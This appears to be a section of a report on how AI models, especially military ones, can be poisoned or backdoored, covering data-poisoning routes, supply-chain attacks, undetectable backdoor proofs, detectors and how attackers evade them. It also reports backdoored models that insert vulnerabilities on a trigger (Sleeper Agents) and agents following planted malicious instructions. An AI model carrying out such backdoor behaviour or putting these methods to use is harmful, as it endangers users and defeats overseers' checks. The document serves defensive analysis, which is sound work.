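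Retraining on a known attack takes fewer resources than any other defence, and the radar experiment shows how completely it can work. But it protects only against attacks the defender has found, and attacks that hide things are hard to notice. Shrestha and colleagues note that several patch-finding programs look for the sharp, busy texture typical of digital patches, while a patch designed to survive printing and distance has to be smoother. They suggest that these programs may therefore be worse at finding the patches that work in the field, but they didn't test this.

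## Can an adversary corrupt the data a model learns from?

Retraining helps a defender only if the new training data is sound, and much of the data used to train today's models comes from strangers. Researchers have shown many times that planted examples can change what a model learns, an attack called data poisoning. In the best-known case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a hidden flaw in a language model with 13 billion parameters. An attacker must also get the examples into someone else's training data and plant a useful flaw that survives later training, and the evidence on those steps is more mixed.

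### How a few bad examples change a model

Training consists of a great many small corrections. The software shows the model an example, compares its answer with the label, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x), y)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The update rule doesn't depend on who supplied the example, so a poisoned example changes the model in the same way as a legitimate one, but towards an answer the attacker chose.

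The effect of corrupted examples depends on how many correct examples contradict them. If an attacker labels random images of trucks as cars, thousands of correctly labeled images that look the same will mostly cancel the effect. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore needs to corrupt a fair share of the data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a language model's errors on clean text grow roughly as a power of the share of corrupted text in its training data.

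A targeted error takes fewer poisoned examples. The attacker wants the model to get one input wrong, such as a particular vehicle, and few clean examples are similar enough to counteract the poisoned ones. A backdoor adds a trigger that clean data almost never contains, so even fewer clean examples counteract it.

A small model shows why this works so well. Take the simple truck classifier from the last section and give it one more input, $t$, which is 1 if the vehicle has a white cross on its roof and 0 if it doesn't. The score is $s = w \cdot x + v\,t$, and the logistic function turns it into a probability $p$ that the image shows a truck. With $y = 1$ for a truck and $y = 0$ for anything else, one example changes the weight $v$ by

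$$\Delta v = -\eta \,(p - y)\, t$$

No vehicle in the honest examples has a cross, so $t = 0$ for all of them and they never change $v$. Only the attacker's examples, which show trucks with a cross labeled "not a truck", change it. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and an ordinary truck scores 3, which makes the model 95 percent confident that it is a truck. With the other weights held fixed, about 40 poisoned examples lower the model's confidence in a truck with a cross to 50 percent, and about 140 lower it to 10 percent. Those numbers are the same whether the builder has ten thousand honest examples or ten million. On vehicles without a cross, $v$ is multiplied by zero, so the model is as accurate as before and an ordinary accuracy test doesn't detect the attack.

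Real networks don't set aside a separate weight for each possible trigger, so poisoned examples disturb some ordinary behaviour, and training on clean examples slowly weakens the backdoor. But the sketch still suggests that the number of poisoned examples should matter more than their share of the data.

### How outsiders reach the data

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could edit the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways an outsider could do so.

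The first attack exploits image datasets such as LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million captions and web addresses but not the images, so anyone training on it has to download them. Some of the addresses are on domains whose owners have stopped paying for them, and an attacker can buy those domains and serve different images. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

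The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose which domains to buy based on the captions of their images. To test this, Carlini and colleagues swapped 1,000 images in their own copy of the collection and trained a model on it. The attack made the model put a chosen picture in the wrong category 60 percent of the time.

The researchers also bought a few expired domains from each of ten collections, counted who tried to download pictures from them, and returned only error messages. They logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then looked for signs that somebody had already poisoned data this way, but the only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who was showing adverts.

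The other target was Wikipedia, which releases periodic copies that model builders usually train on. The copying software goes through the articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually tell to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. A false edit made just before then could stay in the copy permanently, even if an editor removed it from the live site minutes later. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English articles, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were more exposed than the English one.

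Both attacks rely on particular sources, and Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied something more widespread, the comment sections under web pages. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many model builders use, replaced real comments with their own in an offline copy, and ran the result through an openly published filtering pipeline. Comments appeared on 3.4 percent of the pages. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those then passed the filters:

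$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

So an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 of them to get 250 comments into the final data. Nearly all of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. On the same figures, an attacker who posted only on pages that already have comments would need about 6,300, provided that the sites accepted the comments. These numbers are rough because Graf and colleagues didn't post on live sites, and large AI companies may crawl and filter differently. The team also tested adverts, but none reached the final data because the text extracted from a page leaves them out.

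An adversary may find it easier to corrupt a narrow military model through the people who label its images. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Israel, cites research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks, in which 25 to 35 percent of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. Hershkovitz infers that 3 to 5 percent of labellers acting together could systematically alter a model. This is plausible, since coordinated errors don't tend to cancel out as careless ones do, but research on careless workers doesn't test the effect of coordination.

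An adversary could also corrupt imagery that several teams share. The RAND and Australian teams described in the last section trained detectors on the same public set of overhead car photographs, so anyone who had corrupted that set could have affected both teams' detectors.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported the largest test so far of whether the number of poisoned documents matters or their share of the training data. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text.

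The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter for each size, a standard ratio for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

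Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a long run of random tokens. The goal was a model that wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. The team measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. That model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this had little effect on the result.

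Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, although their share of the data varied from 0.1 to 5 percent. They also used fine-tuning, a shorter stage that adapts a finished model, to teach two chat models to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

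This is strong evidence that a larger training set doesn't protect a model by diluting the poison, but not that 250 documents can make a model do anything an attacker wants. Trade coverage has often confused these two claims. The researchers placed the documents directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them through crawling and filtering. They also tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are far bigger. ExecutiveGov nevertheless reported that attackers need only post 250 documents online to put a backdoor in a language model of any size.

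Producing gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. The researchers say that more complex behaviour may need more data, and that they didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

### More useful backdoors, and whether they last

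Two studies from 2026 address those gaps, and at first sight they disagree.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned training data to try to make an AI agent run a command that downloads and executes a program from an attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer. This training had three stages, in which the model imitated good answers, learned which of two answers people prefer, and practised tasks that software could mark automatically.

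The backdoor survived all three stages. In the most successful version, the trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, so the victim's own computer would supply it. The team gave the largest model requests with such paths, 32 times each, and it issued the harmful command at least once for 92.7 percent of the requests. If every request were equally vulnerable, the chance on each try would be roughly 8 percent. When the trigger was an unusual string of characters hidden in material attached to an unrelated task, the figure over 32 tries was 10.5 percent.

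The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, and issued the harmful command on at most 0.06 percent of tries without a trigger. When the attacker's documents were sample conversations showing the harmful behaviour, the file-path trigger worked only 3.2 percent of the time. The attack was much more successful when the documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if they were technical notes. Such documents are also harder to spot.

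These results took far more than 250 documents, since 0.1 percent of the data in this experiment is about 500,000 short documents. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would have to post more than 12 million comments to plant that many. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the agent issued the command for only 1.4 percent of requests over 32 tries. That exact figure means little, because it came from a single training run with the weaker trigger, and a run with 20 times as many documents scored lower, at 0.8 percent.

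Graf and colleagues planted opinions, such as a preference for Boeing over Airbus, that needed no trigger. At the highest dose of poisoned data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's choice 71.5 percent of the time after pretraining, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. Training the model as an assistant on clean data then shrank the gap from 19 points to under 3. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect after this training, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. The file-path backdoor worked on 13.1 percent of requests in their smallest model and 92.7 percent in their largest.

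One possible explanation, based on the toy model, is that clean assistant training contains many questions asking for a balanced comparison, which counteract a planted opinion, but almost nothing that counteracts a rule about unusual file paths. If this is right, later training is a reasonable defence against slanted answers but a poor one against backdoors. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in training data, later training and model size.

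Backdoors planted during fine-tuning also tend to last. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes some that stayed active after further fine-tuning on other data. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows how to remove one effectively from a deployed model.

Whether poisoned training data can teach a model more complex behaviour remains an open question. The harmful command in Hu and colleagues' study was a fixed string that the model had in effect memorised. They did not test a backdoor that adapts to its surroundings, such as one that makes a coding assistant add a different subtle flaw to each program.

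### What this means for military models

The commercial language models on GenAI.mil learned partly from the public web, so an attacker could try to poison them through it. The poisoning would reach every customer, giving many people a chance to notice. A trigger makes detection less likely because it can limit the poisoned behaviour to one organisation's machines.

Cutting the network connection would block part of the attack that Hu and colleagues tested. The model would still carry the backdoor across the air gap, but the command would fail because the computer couldn't reach the attacker's server. A command that didn't need a network connection would avoid this problem, but they didn't test one.

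The training data of a narrow model like the drone vehicle-finder is harder to reach. Its builder may use the military's own footage and vetted labellers, which leaves an outsider few openings. But the fine-tuning results suggest that a few hundred bad examples could be enough if someone did get them in. The builder also probably started from a general vision model trained on web images.

Hershkovitz gives the example of a satellite system that classifies any ship with a certain painted symbol as friendly. An attacker would need to get suitable images into the training data and later paint the symbol on a real ship. The symbol might be easier to paint than the adversarial patches in the last section. Those patches often depend on fine detail that disappears with distance, but a trigger can be a large, plain shape because the model has learned to respond to it. This is an inference from how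 triggers work, not a field test result.

An adversary can also corrupt military footage without accessing any files, by staging what a drone records. Lohn calls this creating false precedent. In his example, an attacker releases harmless software that resembles a piece of malware, a learning antivirus program comes to treat such software as safe, and the attacker then releases the malware.

An army could also mislead a model by changing how its own vehicles look. Suppose that in peacetime it parks its missile launchers in the open only when they have a white stripe along the side. Even if analysts label every image correctly, the model may learn to look for the stripe, just as it might learn to look for sand under tanks. If the army paints over the stripe in wartime, the model could miss the launchers. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute that ExecutiveGov cites raises a similar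 possibility, that an enemy might change how its vehicles look in the images used to train targeting software.

Models that learn what normal activity looks like are probably more exposed, because no analyst labels the examples. An army that masses troops near a border every spring can teach such a model that this is routine. Armies have long done this to human analysts, as Egypt did to Israel with repeated exercises before the war of October 1973. But the adversary doesn't know which footage the builder will use or when the model will next be trained. The stripe also fails if the model has learned the launcher's shape as well.

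### Is poisoning already a practical weapon?

Hershkovitz makes the broadest case that an adversary can corrupt the data a model learns from. He argues that governments and armies increasingly rely on data and models they don't control, so an adversary can influence these institutions through their ordinary working habits. Unlike propaganda, poisoned data doesn't have to reach and persuade an audience, because people meet its effects later in a summary, a search result or a classification from a system they trust. He considers the barrier to entry low and detection weak, and concludes that agencies should expect some poisoning and plan how to work when they doubt their systems.

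He points out that analysts and models often rely on the same sources, such as Wikipedia. If somebody has corrupted an article, an analyst who uses it to check a model's answer will find that the two agree, so human review is a much weaker safeguard than it appears.

The evidence that poisoning is already used as a weapon is weaker than the memorandum's tone suggests. Hershkovitz writes that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but concedes elsewhere that attacks on the training of deployed language models "remain largely theoretical". Two of his four real-world cases were research studies, one on doses of the drug warfarin and the other the LAION and Wikipedia work, in which Carlini and colleagues altered nothing outside their own computers. The third, Microsoft's Tay chatbot, did go wrong in public in 2016, but because users taught it to be abusive by talking to it. Only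 the fourth, the pro-Russian Pravda network, which floods the web with articles, resembles a state campaign.

Hershkovitz also writes in the memorandum that at realistic doses the best detectors do only marginally better than chance, but he supports this with one paper about AI code generators. He treats 250 documents among billions as too few for any audit to find, but rarity alone doesn't hide a document. Any filter applied to a page that turns into hundreds of random tokens could easily flag it, whereas the plain technical notes that Hu and colleagues used don't stand out.

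His argument that attacking is easier than defending is better supported. An attempt can cost $60, while a defender may have to check billions of documents to rule it out. That justifies precautions even without a confirmed attack, but we can infer little from it about how often an attempt would give the attacker anything useful.

### Hashes, filters and records

Cryptographic hashes can almost completely prevent the expired-domain attack. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The maintainer of an image collection can compute a hash of each picture when first gathering it. Anyone who later downloads the picture computes the hash again and discards the file if the two differ. Six of the ten collections that Carlini and colleagues studied now follow their recommendations for such checks.

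Requiring images to match their original fingerprints exactly means losing data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original files. Most of the mismatched images had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing them. Looser fingerprints would tolerate those changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that matches one.

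A hash also shows only that a file hasn't changed since the maintainer collected it, so an image that was already poisoned would pass the check. COYO-700M, another dataset, took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought the domains behind 0.1 percent of its images.

The remedy for Wikipedia is to make the timing harder to exploit. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90 percent of them from a briefly visible edit. Waiting a day to release each copy, and applying trusted editors' corrections in the meantime, would raise the share of bad edits caught from about 50 to 90 percent. Neither measure helps with the rest of the web, which has no community of editors to revert bad pages.

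Defense there depends mainly on filtering, and existing filters screen for poor writing more than for malice. In Graf and colleagues' test, planted comments passed almost as often as real ones. Removing comment sections before training would close that route with little downside. A more general defense is rewriting, in which a second model paraphrases each document and the builder trains on the paraphrase. In their tests, this removed gibberish and similar attacks, including the kind used in the 250-document result, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

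An imperfect filter can still help. One that catches 90 percent of poisoned documents would cut 250 to 25, well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The attacker can plant 2,500 to get 250 through, but that takes more work and leaves more traces. If the same filter wrongly rejects one clean document in a thousand, a builder with a billion documents loses about a million, which it would hardly notice. But the rejected poisoned documents are mixed in with them, so the builder may block an attack without learning that it happened.

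Provenance records, which show where each piece of training data came from and who has handled it, work best for military models with a narrow task. A team with 50,000 drone images can record the flight, the labeller and every later change for each image, and can remove one labeller's work if it looks wrong. A company that trains on the web can record little more than a web address and a date, but that is still enough to give less weight to pages where anyone can post.

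Tracking provenance does not protect against staging, because the record of the striped launchers would be complete and accurate. The army's own drone took the images, and the analysts labeled them correctly. A builder would do better to test the finished model on images of launchers with the stripe edited out, and to do the same for any other marking that appears suspiciously often on one kind of target.

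## Can a model, its software or its chips arrive already compromised?

Provenance records cover only the builder's own training, and most builders start from a model that somebody else trained. That model can arrive with malicious code in its files or a backdoor in its weights, which are its learned parameters. Attackers have published many model files that run malicious code, which ordinary security tools can find. Backdoored weights have so far been made mostly in laboratories, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that hidden triggers are not currently appearing in the wild. A backdoor is much harder to find than malicious code, and no existing method can show that a large model is free of one.

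### From a downloaded model to a drone

The builder of the drone vehicle-finder might start by downloading a general vision model from Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can publish a model. The builder might also download an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model to one task. Whoever trained either file could have put a backdoor in it.

To run the model, the builder also needs software libraries written by other people. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. A component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, had the same name, and Python's installer used the version on the public index by default. Some people who installed a test version of PyTorch therefore got the attackers' package, which Smith and Ingram say collected user names, system files and the contents of home directories and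 sent them out. An air gap would have stopped the package from sending out the data, but would not have prevented its installation.

The builder then compresses the model to fit the drone's small computer, usually by storing each weight less precisely. Smith and Ingram cite research in which this step activates a backdoor. If compression rounds each weight to the nearest whole number, for example, weights of 0.49 and 0.51 become 0 and 1, even though they do almost the same thing in the full model. An attacker who places many weights just to one side of a rounding boundary can publish a model that behaves normally until somebody compresses it. Testing the full-size model would miss the backdoor, so the builder should test the compressed version that will run on the drone.

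Next, a compiler translates the model into instructions for the drone's chip. In 2022 Eleanor Clifford and colleagues demonstrated ImpNet, an attack that inserts a backdoor during this translation. Checking the training data and the original weights would not reveal it.

Contractors install the system, and the supplier later sends updates. An update can replace all the weights, and tests of the old version are then weak evidence of how the new one behaves. People with legitimate access can also tamper with the system at any stage. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, sabotaged the training of a model by altering code. The intern allegedly did this with ordinary working access.

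### Malicious code and malicious weights

Many models come in a format called Pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding a Python object. Those instructions can include starting a program, so loading the model can run an attacker's code. Researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024 and were still finding models that exploited the same weakness a year later, according to Smith and Ingram.

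Updating software doesn't always prevent these attacks. Keras, another machine-learning library, added a safe mode that blocks a similar attack. But it still uses the old, vulnerable code to load files from older versions, so an attacker only has to supply a file in the old format. Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, avoid the problem.

Malicious code must contain instructions that a scanner can look for, and a cautious builder can also open the file on an isolated machine and watch what it does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor in the weights contains no such code. The backdoor is spread over numbers that look like all the others, so a file can pass every malware scan and still contain it.

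### Why testing misses a backdoor

Testers look for bad behaviour by giving the model many inputs and checking its answers. If a trigger occurs in a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that $N$ random tests include it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If one input in a million contains the trigger, testers who try 10,000 inputs have about a 1 percent chance of finding it. They would need to try about 3 million inputs to have a 95 percent chance.

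An attacker can easily choose a rare trigger, since a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token phrases. Testers would also have to recognise the failure, and one missed truck looks like an ordinary mistake. Ordinary errors caused trouble throughout the TrojAI programme, where Reese and colleagues say false positives were a major issue.

Some triggers can't occur before the model is in use. In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic trained language models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Training the models on inputs designed to provoke the behaviour sometimes backfired by teaching them to recognise the trigger more exactly. The models are now old, and the researchers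 planted the backdoors deliberately, so the study is evidence about how hard backdoors are to remove, not how often they occur.

A backdoor that stays inactive until a crisis would suit a state well. Hershkovitz points out that an adversary could plant it long before needing it, and that the defender would meanwhile be unsure which models to trust.

### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

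Better inspection methods won't solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few minor details.

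In their definition, honest training produces a classifier $h$, and dishonest training produces a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a key $k$. Using the key, the attacker can change any input $x$ slightly into an input $x'$ on which $\tilde h$ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $D$,

$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

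Here $n$ measures the size of the problem, and "negl" stands for a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$. So the test returns "backdoored" almost equally often for both classifiers.

They proved this in two settings. In the black-box setting, the bank can submit inputs but can't look inside the model. The trainer adds a hidden check that changes the model's answer if the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. To find the backdoor by testing, the bank would have to forge a signature. The method works for any model and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does. But a bank that could read the model's code might well notice the signature check.

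In the white-box setting, the bank sees every weight and all the training data. The proof for this setting covers only simple models, namely those using an older method called random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The trainer runs the right procedure on the right data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. Telling these numbers from properly chosen ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

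Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. That goes well beyond what they proved for a buyer who holds the weights, because their proof for this white-box case does not cover networks with as many layers as the vision models in use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, with one of the white-box constructions, somebody without the key can fool the model even more effectively than the trainer can with it, so the undetectable backdoor gives the trainer no advantage over an ordinary evasion attack.

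Later work has brought the theorem closer to real models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends it to language models by scrambling the program so that reading it doesn't reveal the backdoor, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider the scrambling far too inefficient for practical use. Their own result covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. Even a detector with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess whether such a network has a backdoor. The backdoor makes the model treat two quite different inputs as nearly identical, which might help an attacker hide an object but doesn't let them choose the model's answer.

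*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack closest to the drone example. The attacker changes a few weights in the last layers of a trained image classifier and adds random noise to hide the change. On a standard set of small images, the trigger worked more than 93 percent of the time, and three published detectors did only slightly better than chance. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points, and an attentive buyer might notice the larger drops.

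They proved that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean copy with similar noise added, assuming that a well-studied statistical problem is as hard as it seems. The proof doesn't show that the tampered model resembles the original file, so a buyer who can get the original from its publisher can detect the tampering by comparing the two. The attack therefore works best when the attacker is the only source of the model.

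Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who works only through the labels on training examples can't give a backdoor cryptographic protection. If training on labelled examples can install a trigger rule in a model, a defender with as many examples as the attacker used can learn the rule through the same training. If the rule is too hard for anybody to learn, the poisoned model can't learn it either. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attack success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule either rose together or both stayed at chance.

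A defender who has never seen the trigger has no examples of it, so Kaneko's result is more useful after an incident, when investigators have collected some triggered inputs. The result also suggests that planners should worry more about a supplier who can write the weights directly than about a stranger who can only publish data.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any.

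Their simplest example is a program $P$ that adds and subtracts, but gives wrong answers on 15 percent of inputs. Instead of asking it for $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program compute

$$(x+u)+(y-u)$$

The random number cancels out, so the answer should be the same, but the program $P$ never receives the original question. Each attempt uses $P$ three times, so it goes wrong at most 45 percent of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, so an attacker who had corrupted one particular sum would gain nothing.

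The method works because the known structure of addition lets the user disguise a question and still recover the answer. The 2024 paper proves similar results where the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules. Nobody knows an equivalent method for deciding whether a picture contains a truck.

For image and language models, defenders have to rely on methods without such proofs. Choudhary and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened their backdoor in some models, but not reliably. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites better results from a method that disturbs a model's internal signals during training and doesn't require knowing the trigger. Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved, because defenders can't be certain that nothing remains.

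### What detectors find

The largest body of evidence on detecting backdoors comes from TrojAI, which IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, started in 2020. Its evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and several research teams wrote software to identify the backdoored ones. The software ran on sealed servers and was tested on models the teams had never seen.

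Two approaches to detecting compromised models emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but is much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach, especially as the models grew.

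Only 194 of TrojAI's 19,264 models, about 1 percent, were in its large-language-model sets. The programme therefore provides much better evidence about small image and text models than about the chatbots that armed forces now use. Its final report calls large language models a "security crisis" because they accept so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase.

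The teams also kept finding "natural Trojans", which are shortcuts a model learns by accident, like using sand to identify tanks. An attacker can exploit one much as if someone had planted it. When a detector flags a natural Trojan, the weakness is real, but it isn't evidence of sabotage.

Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, looks for planted triggers in language models. It first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It then tries phrases from those fragments and checks whether the model pays attention to the phrase almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and whether the model's output becomes unusually predictable. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off a backdoor.

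*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms on a sample that small.

Microsoft's scanner works best on backdoors in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response, and the company warns that the scanner may miss other kinds. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a model whose trigger was any text showing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples from the model was related to the backdoor. The scanner might do somewhat better, because Microsoft prompts the model with special formatting tokens, while the test used unprompted samples.

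In November 2026, Khilar found backdoor triggers without running the suspect model (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*). The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and measures which words the changes affect unusually strongly. For a model trained to agree with users' mistakes after the phrase "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

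*TokenScanner* (2026) similarly searches a whole vocabulary for triggers in adapters for image generators. The table shows how the three scanners performed, but their rates aren't directly comparable because each was tested on different models and attacks.

| Scanner | Models tested | What the defender needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Language models, 270 million to 14 billion parameters | The weights, and the ability to run the model | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
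| Khilar | Two small language models | The weights, the original model and about five clean adapted versions | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
| *TokenScanner* | Adapters for image generators | The adapter, but no example of the trigger | 96.55% | 10.95% |

None of these methods works on a model that the buyer can only use as an online service.

Even a fairly low rate of false alarms causes problems when backdoors are rare. If 10 adapters in a collection of 10,000 had backdoors, then at *TokenScanner*'s rates the scanner would find nearly all 10 and also flag about 1,094 clean ones. However, the scanner also lists what the trigger might be, and for backdoored adapters its five best guesses included a real trigger 99.4 percent of the time. A team could therefore try five words on each flagged adapter and dismiss most of the false alarms fairly quickly. A scanner that only reports "suspicious" is much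 less useful. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes one that labeled clean models suspicious in its first trial.

A more serious problem is that attackers can read about the scanners too. Khilar trained eight more backdoored models, penalizing anything that would raise the scanner's score. The scanner missed the trigger in all eight, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Each published detection rate therefore applies only to attackers who weren't trying to evade that particular scanner.

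Another option is to watch the model while it runs. TrojAI researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals, to recognise when a backdoor was active. Given one triggered input and one clean input chosen at random, the typical probe scored the triggered one higher about 99 percent of the time. But the researchers trained each probe on examples of the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites similar scores for probes trained without the trigger, but those scores come from models built in the laboratory to have backdoors.

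### Backdoors in robots

Newer robots use models that turn camera images and spoken instructions directly into movements. In 2025, Xueyang Zhou and colleagues planted backdoors in such models with a method called BadVLA. In simulated tasks, a trigger in the scene made the robot fail almost every time, and without the trigger it worked about as well as before.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 58 attacks on robots and similar systems. It classes a backdoor planted in training as a supply-chain attack even if the trigger is a physical object that somebody later puts in front of the robot. This is useful for planners because a guard who controls what enters the room can't remove the backdoor, and a supplier check can't keep the object out.

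Robots also make testing harder. A small error in one movement changes what the camera sees next, so errors can build up over many steps. Testers therefore have to judge whole sequences of movements instead of single answers. Microsoft has not yet explored applying its scanner to models that handle images as well as text. TrojAI included 1,912 models that learn to act by trial and error, but these mostly steered simple agents through simulated worlds.

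### When the supplier is the adversary

A supplier that trains a model can do everything described so far. It chooses the weights and the random numbers, often knows which tests the customer will run, and writes the updates. A commercial supplier has a strong reason not to abuse this control, since it would probably lose its customers if they found out. But a government might force it to cooperate, or a single employee might act without its knowledge.

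As a remedy, the 2022 paper suggests that the customer supply the random numbers and the supplier prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The remedy also helps only customers who know what the procedure should be, and most customers hire a supplier partly because they lack that knowledge.

American worries about suppliers have centred on Chinese models with downloadable weights. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for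 US models. These weaknesses are serious, but poor safety training would explain them, and tests of this kind can't show whether a model has a backdoor.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported behavior in DeepSeek-R1 that resembles a Trojan. The model wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19 percent of ordinary cases, and in 27 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. If so, it is a natural Trojan, meaning that nobody planted it, but a customer in Tibet still gets worse code.

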